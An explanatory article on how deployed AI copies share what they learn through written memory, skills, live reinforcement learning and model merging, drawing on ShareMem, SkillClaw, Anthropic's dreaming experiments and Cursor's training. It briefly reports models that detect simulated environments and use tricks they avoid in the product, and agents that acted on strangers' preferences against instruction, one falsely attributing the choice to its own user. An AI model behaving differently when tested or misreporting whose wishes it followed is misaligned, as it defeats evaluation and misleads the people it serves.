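# Pooled learning across deployed AI copies: does it give AI collectives an advantage over human organizations, and should it be gated or logged?

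## What does it mean for deployed copies of an AI to learn together?

In pooled learning, what one running copy of an AI model learns at work becomes available to other copies. A company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies at once, for different customers and on different jobs. The research group Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser.) People in an organization pass on what they know by teaching, writing manuals and working side by side, which takes time and loses detail. Copies of a model might share what they learn in far less time and with far less loss. Some writers think this alone could enable groups of AI copies to outperform human organizations. Sharing would also spread mistakes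 and any instructions that an attacker has planted.

### Why a model forgets a session

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network, which is a huge set of connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output. A saved version of the weights is a checkpoint. To deploy a model, the developer loads a checkpoint onto many machines, and each running session or agent is a copy, or instance. Copies of one checkpoint have identical weights and differ only in the text they are processing.

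The context window holds the text a model is working from. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this includes the user's instructions, the files the model has read and its own responses. A model can adapt a good deal within one window. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, described writing essays with a model whose first few suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it the result, its next suggestions were better. The improvement was lost when the session ended because the model's weights had not changed.

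Suppose a shipping company uses a copy of an AI as a coding agent. A program that sends each night's orders to the accounts department fails about once a week. After reading error records for an hour, the copy finds that a widely used software library silently drops any database connection that has been idle for ten minutes, and the program fails when it tries to write to the dead connection. The copy fixes this by adding one line that tests the connection before each write, and the session ends. A month later the same library breaks another of the company's programs, and the copy assigned to fix it has to diagnose the problem from scratch.

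Developers usually freeze a model's weights at release instead of letting them change as each copy works. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's guide, gives two reasons. Training on new material tends to overwrite what the network had already learned, sometimes suddenly and almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. And a model that updated on every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt.

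Products that seem to remember a user mostly work around this by saving notes in a separate file or database and loading some of them into a later session. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) describes an AI that remembers you as "simply designed to read selected notes." Writers disagree about whether this counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a broader definition. It notes that older research assumed learning happens before deployment, in the weights, and by gradient-based training (many small corrections that reduce a measured error). The survey drops all three assumptions and counts outside memory as well.

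Continual learning, in the wider definition, is any learning that persists after deployment, whether in weights or in outside memory. This definition suits pooled learning better because the second copy at the shipping company can save an hour wherever the fix is stored.

### Who else can use the fix

An AI copy can keep what it learns without sharing it with other copies. Claude Code's auto memory feature, for example, lets the model write notes for its own later sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, these notes stay on one machine, so they do not help an engineer working on another. Even the subagents that a session starts to handle parts of a job do not normally load the main conversation's notes. Auto memory also leaves out debugging fixes, on the grounds that the model can work them out from the code. That is reasonable for the program the copy has just repaired, but it does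 not help when another program has the same fault.

Learning for a whole team or company needs a store that several people's copies can read. In Claude Code, a team can keep a project instruction file alongside its code, and an administrator can push a managed file to every machine in the organization. GitHub, which hosts software projects, instead separates memory by user and by repository (one project's code and its history) in its Copilot assistant. A user's preferences apply wherever that user works. Facts about a repository are available to everyone who uses the memory feature there, but GitHub keeps them within that repository for privacy and security. In an example from GitHub (2026) much like the shipping company's, Copilot is reviewing a proposed change when it finds that a version number appears in three files and must be the same in all of them. It can store that rule for future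 tasks. Under these limits, the connection fix would reach everybody working on the order program, but not the second program if that were in another repository.

A company can also share memory more widely among its agents. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that many agents can use, including company-wide stores that can be read-only for most of them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later addition called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns no single agent could see, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. If five copies in five departments each met the dropped connection once, a process that read all five sessions could recognize that they had the same fault.

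The widest scope is every copy at every customer. The shipping company's rivals, hospitals and banks probably use the same library. They can benefit only if the lesson is shared outside the company, and how it is shared matters a great deal.

### Three routes from one copy to the rest

The simplest route is shared memory. The copy writes a note that the library drops idle connections and saves it where other copies will look. If the lesson is a procedure, the copy can save it as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads when a task requires it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies the use of skills in program repair. The agent revises its skills after feedback, stores them and retrieves them for later tasks, while the underlying model stays frozen.

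Retraining a model on its use puts the lesson into the weights. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with its Composer model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company gathers billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into reward scores, adjusts the weights to earn higher scores, then tests the new checkpoint and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that rolling out a checkpoint of Cursor's autocomplete model and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. They contrast this with the usual industry practice of releasing a new model every few months.

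In such a system, when the shipping company's engineers keep the added line, the training process may count that as a success and make the model very slightly more likely to suggest similar lines to everyone, without anyone writing the fix down. Jackson and colleagues describe the training signal as noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. A fix that worked once at one firm may therefore have no useful effect on the model, while one that worked at five hundred firms probably will have one.

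The remaining route is model merging. Each firm's copy trains on that firm's work, and the developer then combines the resulting weight changes into one model. Hinton has averaging these changes in mind when he argues, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, that digital minds can share knowledge far better than biological ones. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel distinguishes updating one user's weights from pooling all the separate versions back into the main model. He thinks pooling may be harder, but he expects developers to manage it.

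| Route | What is stored | How fast it spreads | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory | Notes, records and skills, in files | As soon as another copy loads the note | Yes, it is ordinary text |
| Retraining on use | New weights, in a new checkpoint | Hours at Cursor; months for ordinary releases | No; people can only test how the model behaves |
| Model merging | Weight changes from several copies, combined in one model | After the copies have trained and the developer has merged, tested and released the result | No; people can only test how the model behaves |

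The pooling delay is the time between one copy learning something and other copies being able to use it. Written memory has the shortest delay, and *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can also inspect it, edit it and move it between agents. But it holds only what somebody can put into words. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student plays once, writes notes for the next and leaves. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt. He grants that this is less of a problem in software, because so much of the work is already text. The connection fix fits into a sentence, but a practiced engineer's sense of which error record to open first may not, and probably has to go into the weights.

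### The claim that pooling is a threshold

Patel's 2025 post mostly argues for patience. He argued that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context and learn from their failures, which models could not do. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

He then asked what would happen once models could learn on the job as people do. Companies would deploy them throughout the economy, and each copy would learn its own job. But "unlike humans, these models can amalgamate their learnings across all their copies", so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. He wrote that such a system might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without further algorithmic progress, and called this prospect a "broadly deployed intelligence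 explosion". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that people underestimate advanced AI because they fail to picture billions of humanlike intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings".

"No further algorithmic progress" applies only after somebody has solved continual learning, which is itself an algorithmic problem, and one for which Patel saw no obvious solution. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, and expected companies to release broken early versions long before that. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the rise might not be so rapid if learning of this quality needs a great deal of computing power.

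The phrase "intelligence explosion" predates Patel's scenario and usually refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Patel distinguishes his scenario from this, and the shipping company example illustrates the difference. Under recursive self-improvement, copies working as AI researchers would find a better way to train models, and the next model would diagnose the dropped connection in a minute without having seen the problem before. Under pooled learning, the model can have the answer without being any better at diagnosis, because another copy already spent an hour finding it.

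Recursive self-improvement needs research ideas and computing power, and much of it could take place inside one laboratory. Pooled learning needs customers, real tasks and time for the results to come in. A ban on AI systems doing AI research would therefore halt recursive self-improvement but not pooled learning, while a rule that kept every customer's data apart would have roughly the opposite effect.

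They could still reinforce each other, since copies employed as AI researchers could pool what they learn about research. Pooled learning also has its own feedback loop. As Patel described it in 2026, the company with the best model attracts more and harder work, and the model improves by learning from that work. This loop is driven by market demand and doesn't require new ideas from AI researchers, whether human or artificial.

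Patel describes a collective advantage, which a group gets from copying, sharing and coordination rather than from more able individuals. A firm of a thousand people has a thousand people's experience, but no employee has all of it. Whether a pool of AI copies would escape that limit is a separate question from whether the copies are clever.

### Shared knowledge without a single mind

Copies of one AI that together learn every job would in some ways resemble a single mind with many bodies. Copies of one checkpoint start with the same knowledge and trained habits, and they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. With pooling, they would also learn much of what the others have found out.

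Copies that share what they learn can still serve different aims. If the connection fix reaches a rival shipping company, the rival's copy will use it to serve the rival. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which agents share procedures across users but keep each user's preferences in a private store that only that user's agent can consult. The paper compares this system with a version that also showed agents other people's preferences, labeled as hints. On a benchmark of delivery, travel and in-store tasks, agents running one of the four models tested succeeded 29.1% of the time when they shared only procedures, 26.9% when they shared nothing, and 25.9% when they shared both procedures and preferences. The gap between the two kinds of sharing was smaller for the other three models, and for one of them it was only 0.2 points.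 Preferences about deliveries are a modest stand-in for goals, but the result shows that agents can share know-how without sharing preferences.

Copies also don't need to share a point of view. Anthropic sells a feature in which one agent does a task and a separate grader checks the work against written criteria. The grader has its own context window so that the first agent's reasoning won't sway it. Patel expects continual learning to make AI minds more varied than they are now, because models that learn from different experience will diverge. Pooling makes them more alike, so how varied they become will depend on how much of that experience goes back into a common model.

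Knowledge is easiest to separate from aims in written memory, because a person can read an entry and see whether it describes a software library or a customer's wishes. Retraining and merging change the weights that produce all of a model's behavior, so a pooled update can change what every copy tends to do as well as what it knows.

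## How do copies share what they learn through written memory?

Written memory moves a lesson from one copy to another in five steps. The system records a session, extracts a lesson from the record, compares it with what is already stored, saves it, and retrieves it when another copy has a related task. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything the second copy gains must come from the text it reads.

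### From one session to the next copy

The shipping company's record has to include more than the repaired program. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a session's whole sequence: the user's request, each action the agent took, each error or result that came back, and the final answer. It keeps all of this because most of the failures it is meant to fix are procedural. When an agent calls a tool with the wrong format or skips a check, the evidence is in the middle of the session and often not in the answer. In the case of the dropped connection, the useful evidence is the error that appeared after ten idle minutes.

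A model then reads the record and writes the lesson. ShareMem, which is the system Hu and colleagues built to share procedures while keeping preferences private, has strict instructions for this step. The model must write one procedure of three to eight steps, say when it applies and warn how it can fail. If the session taught nothing reusable, it must write nothing. Placeholders replace names, addresses, dates and prices. Written this way, the connection fix would apply when a scheduled program sometimes fails on a database write, and it would tell the agent to find out how long the connection sits idle and to test it before each write. (Hu and colleagues wrote these instructions for delivery and travel tasks. They also ban product names, and a literal reading would remove the name of the faulty library, which is probably the most useful word in the note.)

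Next the system compares the new lesson with related entries. Without this step, the store fills up with near-duplicates and outdated facts. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If the library's makers raise the idle limit to thirty minutes and the store keeps the old note beside the new one, a copy will sometimes retrieve the old limit. In ShareMem the model can therefore add, replace or remove an entry, or leave the store unchanged.

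Retrieving a saved entry is more complicated than saving it. An embedding model turns the new task and every stored entry into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The system picks the entries closest to the task, and another model usually ranks them. The best few go into the new copy's context window. Most systems limit how many entries a copy receives, because they take up room and can distract as well as help.

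### ShareMem: one pool for know-how, private stores for preferences

Hu and colleagues consider an organization in which each employee has a personal agent with its own history. Each agent keeps a local pool of experiences and a separate store of its user's preferences, and all the agents can read one shared pool.

A lesson reaches the shared pool in two stages. After a session τ, the system fetches up to five related entries N from the user's local pool E, and a model edits that pool:

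(E′, Δ) = U_local(E, τ; N)

Here E′ is the pool after editing and Δ is the set of edits. Only Δ goes on to the next stage, where the model compares it with related entries M in the shared pool R:

R′ = U_shared(R, Δ; M)

If a session changed nothing locally, Δ is empty and the shared pool stays the same. When an agent deletes an entry from its own user's pool, the corresponding shared entry may remain because other people's sessions may still support it.

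To test whether the local stage helped, Hu and colleagues compared the two-stage system with a version that wrote raw sessions straight into the shared pool and another that added entries but never revised them. They used MemoryCode, a benchmark that checks whether an agent keeps following a user's coding rules over many sessions. On the three test subsets, the two-stage system ended with 40, 17 and 1 shared entries, direct writing with 67, 79 and 82, and the add-only version with more than 460 each time. The two-stage system scored highest on every subset and used about half as many tokens as direct writing to build its memory. Oddly, its best score came from the subset with a single shared entry. One entry can't hold much know-how, so it may have been a reminder to look up the user's rules before writing any code.

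For each new task, the agent receives at most five experiences from the local and shared pools combined. The system takes up to 25 candidates from each pool, starting with the closest scope (such as the same website), and ranks them in one list with no places reserved for either pool. Experiences from related websites only fill places that are still empty. Separately, the agent receives up to ten preferences from its own user's store at the start and can search that store again as it works, but it cannot search other users' stores.

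Hu and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks, Mind2Web, VitaBench 2.0 and MemoryCode. In Mind2Web, the agent sees recorded pages from real websites and must choose the right element and action at each step. VitaBench 2.0 has 56 simulated users who order deliveries, book travel and buy things in shops. The table compares agents that had only their own user's experience with agents that also had the shared pool.

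| Model | Mind2Web, steps correct (%) | VitaBench 2.0, tasks completed (%) | MemoryCode, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1 → 47.2 | 26.9 → 29.1 | 66.4 → 69.3 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 44.2 → 48.0 | 22.6 → 25.0 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7 → 43.1 | 18.3 → 19.7 | 56.2 → 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 → 47.6 | 21.9 → 23.1 | 68.1 → 69.0 |

Sharing helped in all twelve comparisons, but the gains were small. They were 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points on Mind2Web, about 1.8 points on average on VitaBench 2.0, and 0.16 to 2.91 points on MemoryCode.

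The Mind2Web figures overstate the benefit of sharing in two ways. First, Hu and colleagues gave each website's training examples to one user and its test tasks to another, so an agent without the shared pool had never seen the site it was working on. When they distributed the examples so that nearly every user had some for the relevant site, the gain disappeared. That result is relevant to whether adding more copies keeps adding knowledge. Second, the examples were demonstrations by people. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with recordings of agents attempting the same tasks, mistakes included, Qwen's score with sharing fell from 46.6% to 40.7% and its score without sharing fell from 41.9% to 40.4%, which reduced the advantage of sharing from 4.7 points to 0.3. So most of the Mind2Web gain came from sharing human demonstrations, and very little remained when the agents had to learn from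 one another's unfiltered work.

Filtering brought some of the gain back. In a further test, agents started with empty pools and learned only from their own attempts. Sharing added 0.7 points when the pool accepted any attempt with at least half its steps right, and 2.75 points when the threshold was 90%, even though far fewer attempts qualified. VitaBench 2.0's pools also began empty, and took lessons only from tasks that agents had completed in full. Its gain of 1.8 points, over a success rate of about 22%, is the better guide to what copies can teach each other.

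Most of that 22% came from knowing the user's preferences. The four models completed between 5.5% and 8.7% of the VitaBench tasks with no memory, and between 17.5% and 26.9% when given their own user's preferences. Adding that user's past experiences made almost no difference.

### Why other people's preferences got in the way

Preferences help a lot, but sharing them between users led to lower average scores than ShareMem for every model on both benchmarks that have preferences. Share-All, the version of the system that shared them, reserved at least seven of an agent's ten preference entries for its own user and let labeled hints from other people fill the rest. On VitaBench 2.0, it scored an average of about 1.5 points lower than ShareMem. On MemoryCode, the loss ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek to 7.6 for Gemma, which did worse with everyone's preferences than with its own user's alone.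 There were a few exceptions on stricter measures. For example, Gemini succeeded on all three attempts at slightly more VitaBench tasks with Share-All.

One problem is that other people's preferences can crowd out the user's own. When Hu and colleagues removed the reserved places and ranked all preferences by similarity to the request, fewer than two of the ten entries on average belonged to the agent's own user, and performance fell. If the request is about milk tea, for example, many people have preferences about it, and most of those match the request at least as closely as the user's own.

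Agents also acted on the wrong person's preferences. One user's memory recorded a preference for extra ice in a drink, but the agent ordered it hot, as another user had once done, and attributed the choice to its own user's past preference. Another agent booked and paid for a business-class flight to Seoul because a stranger liked business class. In both cases the preference was correctly labeled and the agent had been instructed not to copy it. Hu and colleagues confirmed this kind of misuse in about 3.4% of the failed tasks in which an agent had seen other people's preferences. That is a small share of the failures, but the drop in score it would have to explain on VitaBench is also small. Across models, the rate of misuse doesn't match the drop in score very closely. Gemini misused preferences most often on VitaBench but lost only 0.2 points there, while Gemma misused them most often on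 MemoryCode and lost the most.

A private store avoids both problems. It also seems the right default for ordinary privacy reasons, and the experiment suggests that it lowers performance little or not at all.

### SkillClaw: revising skills overnight

ShareMem stores short experiences that the system selects for each task. Ma and colleagues at Alibaba built SkillClaw, which works on skills, and these are longer. Its agents run on OpenClaw, a system for personal AI assistants, and share one set of skills. In most such systems, people write and install skills by hand.

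During the day the agents work normally and upload their session records. The system groups the sessions by skill, so each skill's group contains every session in which any user's agent loaded it. Sessions that used no skill go into a separate group. Ma and colleagues call this grouping a natural ablation, meaning it works somewhat like an experiment. The skill is the same in every session in its group, so differences in outcome show where the skill works and where it fails. One user would rarely run a skill in enough different situations to reveal this.

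An AI agent called the evolver reads each group of sessions, then refines the skill, creates a new one for a recurring procedure, or skips the group if there is too little evidence. It reads successful and failed sessions together, using the successes to decide which parts of the skill to leave alone and the failures to decide what to change. In the group without a skill, it looks for procedures that are specific enough to teach and likely to come up again.

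At night the system tests each proposal. It picks relevant tasks from the day's work, runs them with the old skill and the new one on users' idle machines, and has a model compare the results. If the new version does better, every agent gets it the next morning, so the pooling delay is about a day. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared skills can't get worse over time, but that depends on how reliable the nightly test is.

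Ma and colleagues tested the system in a six-day simulation with eight users, all working on tasks from WildClawBench, a set of long and fairly realistic agent tasks. They report results for four of the benchmark's six categories. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max model did all the work, including that of the evolver and the nightly judge.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | When the score rose | What the system had added the night before |
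|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | Day 2 | Strictly ordered steps for turning Slack messages into a brief for executives |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.6% | Day 2, then Day 4 | Before Day 2, a check that a file exists before the agent tries to read it; before Day 4, nothing |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | Day 2 | A check that the working folder and input files are in order |
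| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 32.0% | Day 5 | Nothing |

The skills that made a difference were simple. Two of the three that preceded a rise on Day 2 are instructions to make sure the agent's files are where it expects them. The evolver also wrote more ambitious procedures, such as a pipeline for turning documents and videos into posters, but they failed the nightly test. Over the six nights, the evolver proposed new text for these four categories 19 times, and 6 proposals passed.

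The last column of the table casts doubt on the headline gains. Search and retrieval rose from 30.0% to 34.6% on Day 4, and safety and alignment rose from 24.0% to 32.0% on Day 5, although the skills had not changed the night before in either case. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise in search to a sequence of improvements, but their nightly record lists only one accepted skill in that category. If scores for the same skills can rise by 4.6 or 8 points from one test to the next, the 6.3-point gain that followed a new skill in social interaction could also be partly luck.

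The results table also compares each day with Day 1, but not with a single user whose agent revised its skills every night in the same way. An agent with one user would learn quite quickly from that user's failures to check that a file exists. The simulation therefore gives some evidence that revising skills helps, but much less that eight users' experience is better than one's.

### Anthropic's experiments with dreaming

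Anthropic introduced dreaming, its offline review of past sessions, at a developer conference in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). According to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of public notes on the feature, a dream takes one memory store and up to 100 session transcripts, runs for a few minutes to a few hours, and writes a new store. The old store stays unchanged, and a developer decides whether future sessions will use the new one.

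In November 2026, Anthropic published *The components of agent memory*, a research post on how such memory behaves. Some of its experiments concern one agent's memory, and others memory that several agents build together.

The one-agent experiments show mainly that newer models take better notes. In one of them, Claude answers a series of questions about a database. Each question starts a fresh session, and only a folder of notes carries over. After each answer, Claude is told the correct one and can add to the notes. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, gives the average rewards. With notes, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. These gains are much larger than any ShareMem got from sharing experience between users, but the setting is also much easier, because the questions all concern the same database and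 Claude is told the right answer every time.

According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 5 usually recorded a rule together with how it knew the rule was right. Without a reminder, Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. A one-line reminder to read the notes and test its guesses almost doubled Sonnet 4.6's score. A company that pools lessons among weaker models could easily end up with good notes that the copies seldom read.

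Anthropic also had Claude play *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about ten thousand steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, one for nearly every battle and object, and had won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had written nine files and won four badges. It left out whatever the screen already showed and wrote down plans and rules that it had tested.

This game also provides the clearest case of a dream correcting a mistake. Claude had noted that a landmark was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west, so it kept falling off the same ledge. A dream compared the note with the transcript, found the error and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, Claude reached the next city at its 1,935th action, according to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*. Neither the run that kept the wrong note nor a run without any memory got past the mountain. This is a single episode from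 one game, but it shows why a system should keep raw transcripts after it has extracted the lessons, since the dream could not have checked the note without one.

Anthropic tested memory shared by several agents on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions of dreaming, agents running Opus 5 read files, wrote linked wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Each session continued where the last had stopped, and the agents coordinated through a shared log. Anthropic then asked Claude 25 questions about the company and graded the answers against a list of criteria. With only the wiki to consult, Claude met 13% of the criteria after two sessions and 48% after all 128. It met 53% with an ordinary search of the files and no wiki. With both search and the wiki, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

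So the agents' joint work added eight points to the score a search engine got alone on a 25-question test. The lessons they pooled were also unusual, because they came from reading a library and summarizing it for each other, whereas the copy at the shipping company learned from a job that went wrong. The experiment is better evidence about whether many copies can build one body of notes without getting in each other's way than about learning from experience.

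In another test, which dealt with the contracts of a company up for sale, the agents did get in each other's way. Several of them wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time and overwrote each other's entries, a problem familiar to human offices. A legal brief based on their wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Anthropic then had Claude reflect on the failure, rewrite the instructions for building the wiki and start again. The new instructions applied an equally familiar fix by giving each contract its own page, written by one agent that quoted the terms word for word. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams* reports that the next brief contained all 57 facts.

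A wiki isn't always worth writing. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required combining several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. Where the answer was usually in a single document, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case the agents turned ten documents into 68 wiki pages that were longer in total than the originals.

Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, goes further and doubts that agents need to process their experience in advance. Writing for the company Hatchery, Kumar reports that an agent that simply searches its own raw logs matches or beats specialized memory systems on all the major benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing when the model is strong. The idea has some appeal because an agent searching a log already knows what it is looking for, while an agent writing a note has to guess what will matter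 later. ShareMem's results are mixed. Qwen did better on VitaBench 2.0 with a user's entire history in its context than with ShareMem's selection, but far worse on MemoryCode.

Raw logs are hard to pool, however, because they can expose private information. If a bank's copy had found the dropped connection, its log would contain the names of the bank's systems, some of its data and perhaps a password. The bank might agree to share one sentence about a software library, but it would never let a shipping company's agent search the log. Organizations can share written lessons because a person or model has removed the private details.

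### What doesn't fit in a note

Patel's saxophone students each play once and leave notes for the next, so they never get to practice. A real student plays, hears a bad sound, adjusts and tries again hundreds of times, and so learns to control her breath and fingers. She can warn the next student in her notes about squeaking on the high notes, but she can't pass on the control needed to avoid it.

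One small test by Ma and colleagues suggests that written skills help AI agents more with some jobs than with others. They gave an agent three jobs, revised its skills once and gave it the jobs again. The agent had been failing to save a report because nobody had told it where the report should go or in what format. Once the skill included this, the agent's score rose from 28.3% to 100%. Its score for pulling basic information out of a text rose from 21.7% to 69.6%, but its score for working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Ma and colleagues suggest that working out deadlines depends more on nuanced reasoning, which a written procedure does little to improve.

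The usual reply to Patel is that much office work is like saving the report. Even a competent new employee spends months learning which folder the invoices go in, who has to approve a refund and which program fails on Sundays, and all of that can be written down. Copies of a modern model are also not beginners like the saxophone students. They can already program, summarize and draft, and they mostly lack knowledge of the place they work in. Patel accepts part of this, at least for software work.

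The gains from notes in Anthropic's database experiment partly support this reply. But working out deadlines from a pile of messages is also office work, and performance on it barely improved. A person gets better at this by misjudging a few deadlines and being corrected, and would struggle to write down what changed. For a model to learn the same way, the corrections have to change its weights.

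## How does everyday use retrain the model that every copy runs?

Programmers who use Cursor give its models feedback as they work, mostly without meaning to. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers give feedback on a suggestion by accepting it or typing something else. Reinforcement learning uses this kind of feedback to change the model's weights. A program scores the result of each action with a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In live training, Cursor repeats this process and releases each tested checkpoint to everyone, including people whose feedback wasn't used to train it.

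### From a keystroke to a change in the weights

Jackson and colleagues explain Tab's reward with a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

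0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance gains 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so Tab does better to hold it back. Nobody has to give Tab an estimate of p, because training favors weights that behave as if they contained one. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.)

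The basic update, known as a policy gradient, is

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) · Σ R(s, a) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the sum Σ runs over N recorded examples. In each example, the state s is the code and the cursor's position in it, the action a is the suggestion or the choice to show nothing, and R(s, a) is the reward. The policy, π_θ(a | s), is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s. Moving the weights in the direction ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) makes that action more likely, and the learning rate α, a small number, sets how far they move. The weights move in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

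All the new information comes from the reward, R. If every action earned the same reward, the updates would cancel out on average, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so training can't make them all more likely at once. A model that trained on its own suggestions, with nobody reacting to them, would therefore learn nothing on average.

User reactions can be a crude training signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer turns away to answer the phone, the model is trained as if its suggestion were bad. Such errors average out over enough programmers, which is one reason the method needs so many users.

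A reward also carries very little information about why an action worked. When the shipping company's engineers keep the line that tests the database connection, the training process receives a number that doesn't identify a library or a ten-minute limit. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure, say that a model learns about software libraries and common patterns mainly by predicting the next word fragment in large amounts of code. Reinforcement learning, they say, then refines its behavior. Cassano's theory, which he admits has nothing to back it up, is that a model has learned from text by both experts and struggling students, and that early reinforcement learning mostly trains it to act like the experts.

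If that is right, live training should spread habits, such as testing a connection before each write, better than it spreads facts, such as which library drops connections.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The update formula is only correct if the recorded actions came from the model it is updating. Suppose a checkpoint adds long comments to 30% of its code and users dislike most of them. After one update it adds them to 10%, which is about right. If Cursor then trained on the old records again, the original rejections would push the model further, until it left out comments that users wanted. Jackson and colleagues give this risk of overshooting as one reason to train Composer with on-policy data, meaning data collected from the current checkpoint.

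So each update requires releasing the model and waiting for users to react. Cursor shortened this cycle to 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab and about five hours for Composer, its larger coding agent. It did so to keep the mathematics sound, and faster pooling was a side effect.

The slow part of the five hours is finding out what worked, and copying the weights can have taken almost none of that time. When Cursor trained Composer 2 on simulated tasks, it had to send new versions of a one-terabyte model to computers on other continents every few minutes. Only some of the weights change at each step, so it sent just the differences, which Dzhulgakov put at perhaps a twentieth of the full size. The transfer usually took less than a minute, and the receiving machines paused for about thirty seconds to load the result. Cursor uses the same technology in its live loop.

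Live training also wastes computing power. Cassano says graphics processors sit idle for long periods because training has to wait for users. In a simulation, the developer can let the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real user provides only one. If that attempt is bad, it annoys a customer, while a bad attempt in a simulation just uses computing time. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage a cherry on top. It can't build a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give it feedback.

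Jackson and colleagues point out that a developer can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the programmer directing the work. According to Cassano, models can also sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment, and then try tricks that they don't use in the product.

The cycle will probably get longer. At the time of Cursor's report, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An agent that works alone all afternoon gets feedback less often, though the feedback is clearer because the user is judging a finished job. Other work with slow results has the same limit. If a copy advises a firm on which warehouse to lease, nobody will know for months whether the advice was good, and a five-hour training cycle doesn't shorten that wait.

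Long tasks also make it hard to tell which of several hundred steps earned the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a partial remedy. If Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. Cursor then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This training gives the model much more information about its mistake than a single score for the whole session would. Cursor describes using this method in Composer 2.5's main training and doesn't mention live users.

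### What Cursor gained

Tab's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of coding, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer bad ones. The model had mainly learned when to show nothing, which is a fairly small thing to learn, though useful at 400 million requests a day.

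Cursor ran an A/B test for Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users at the same time. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

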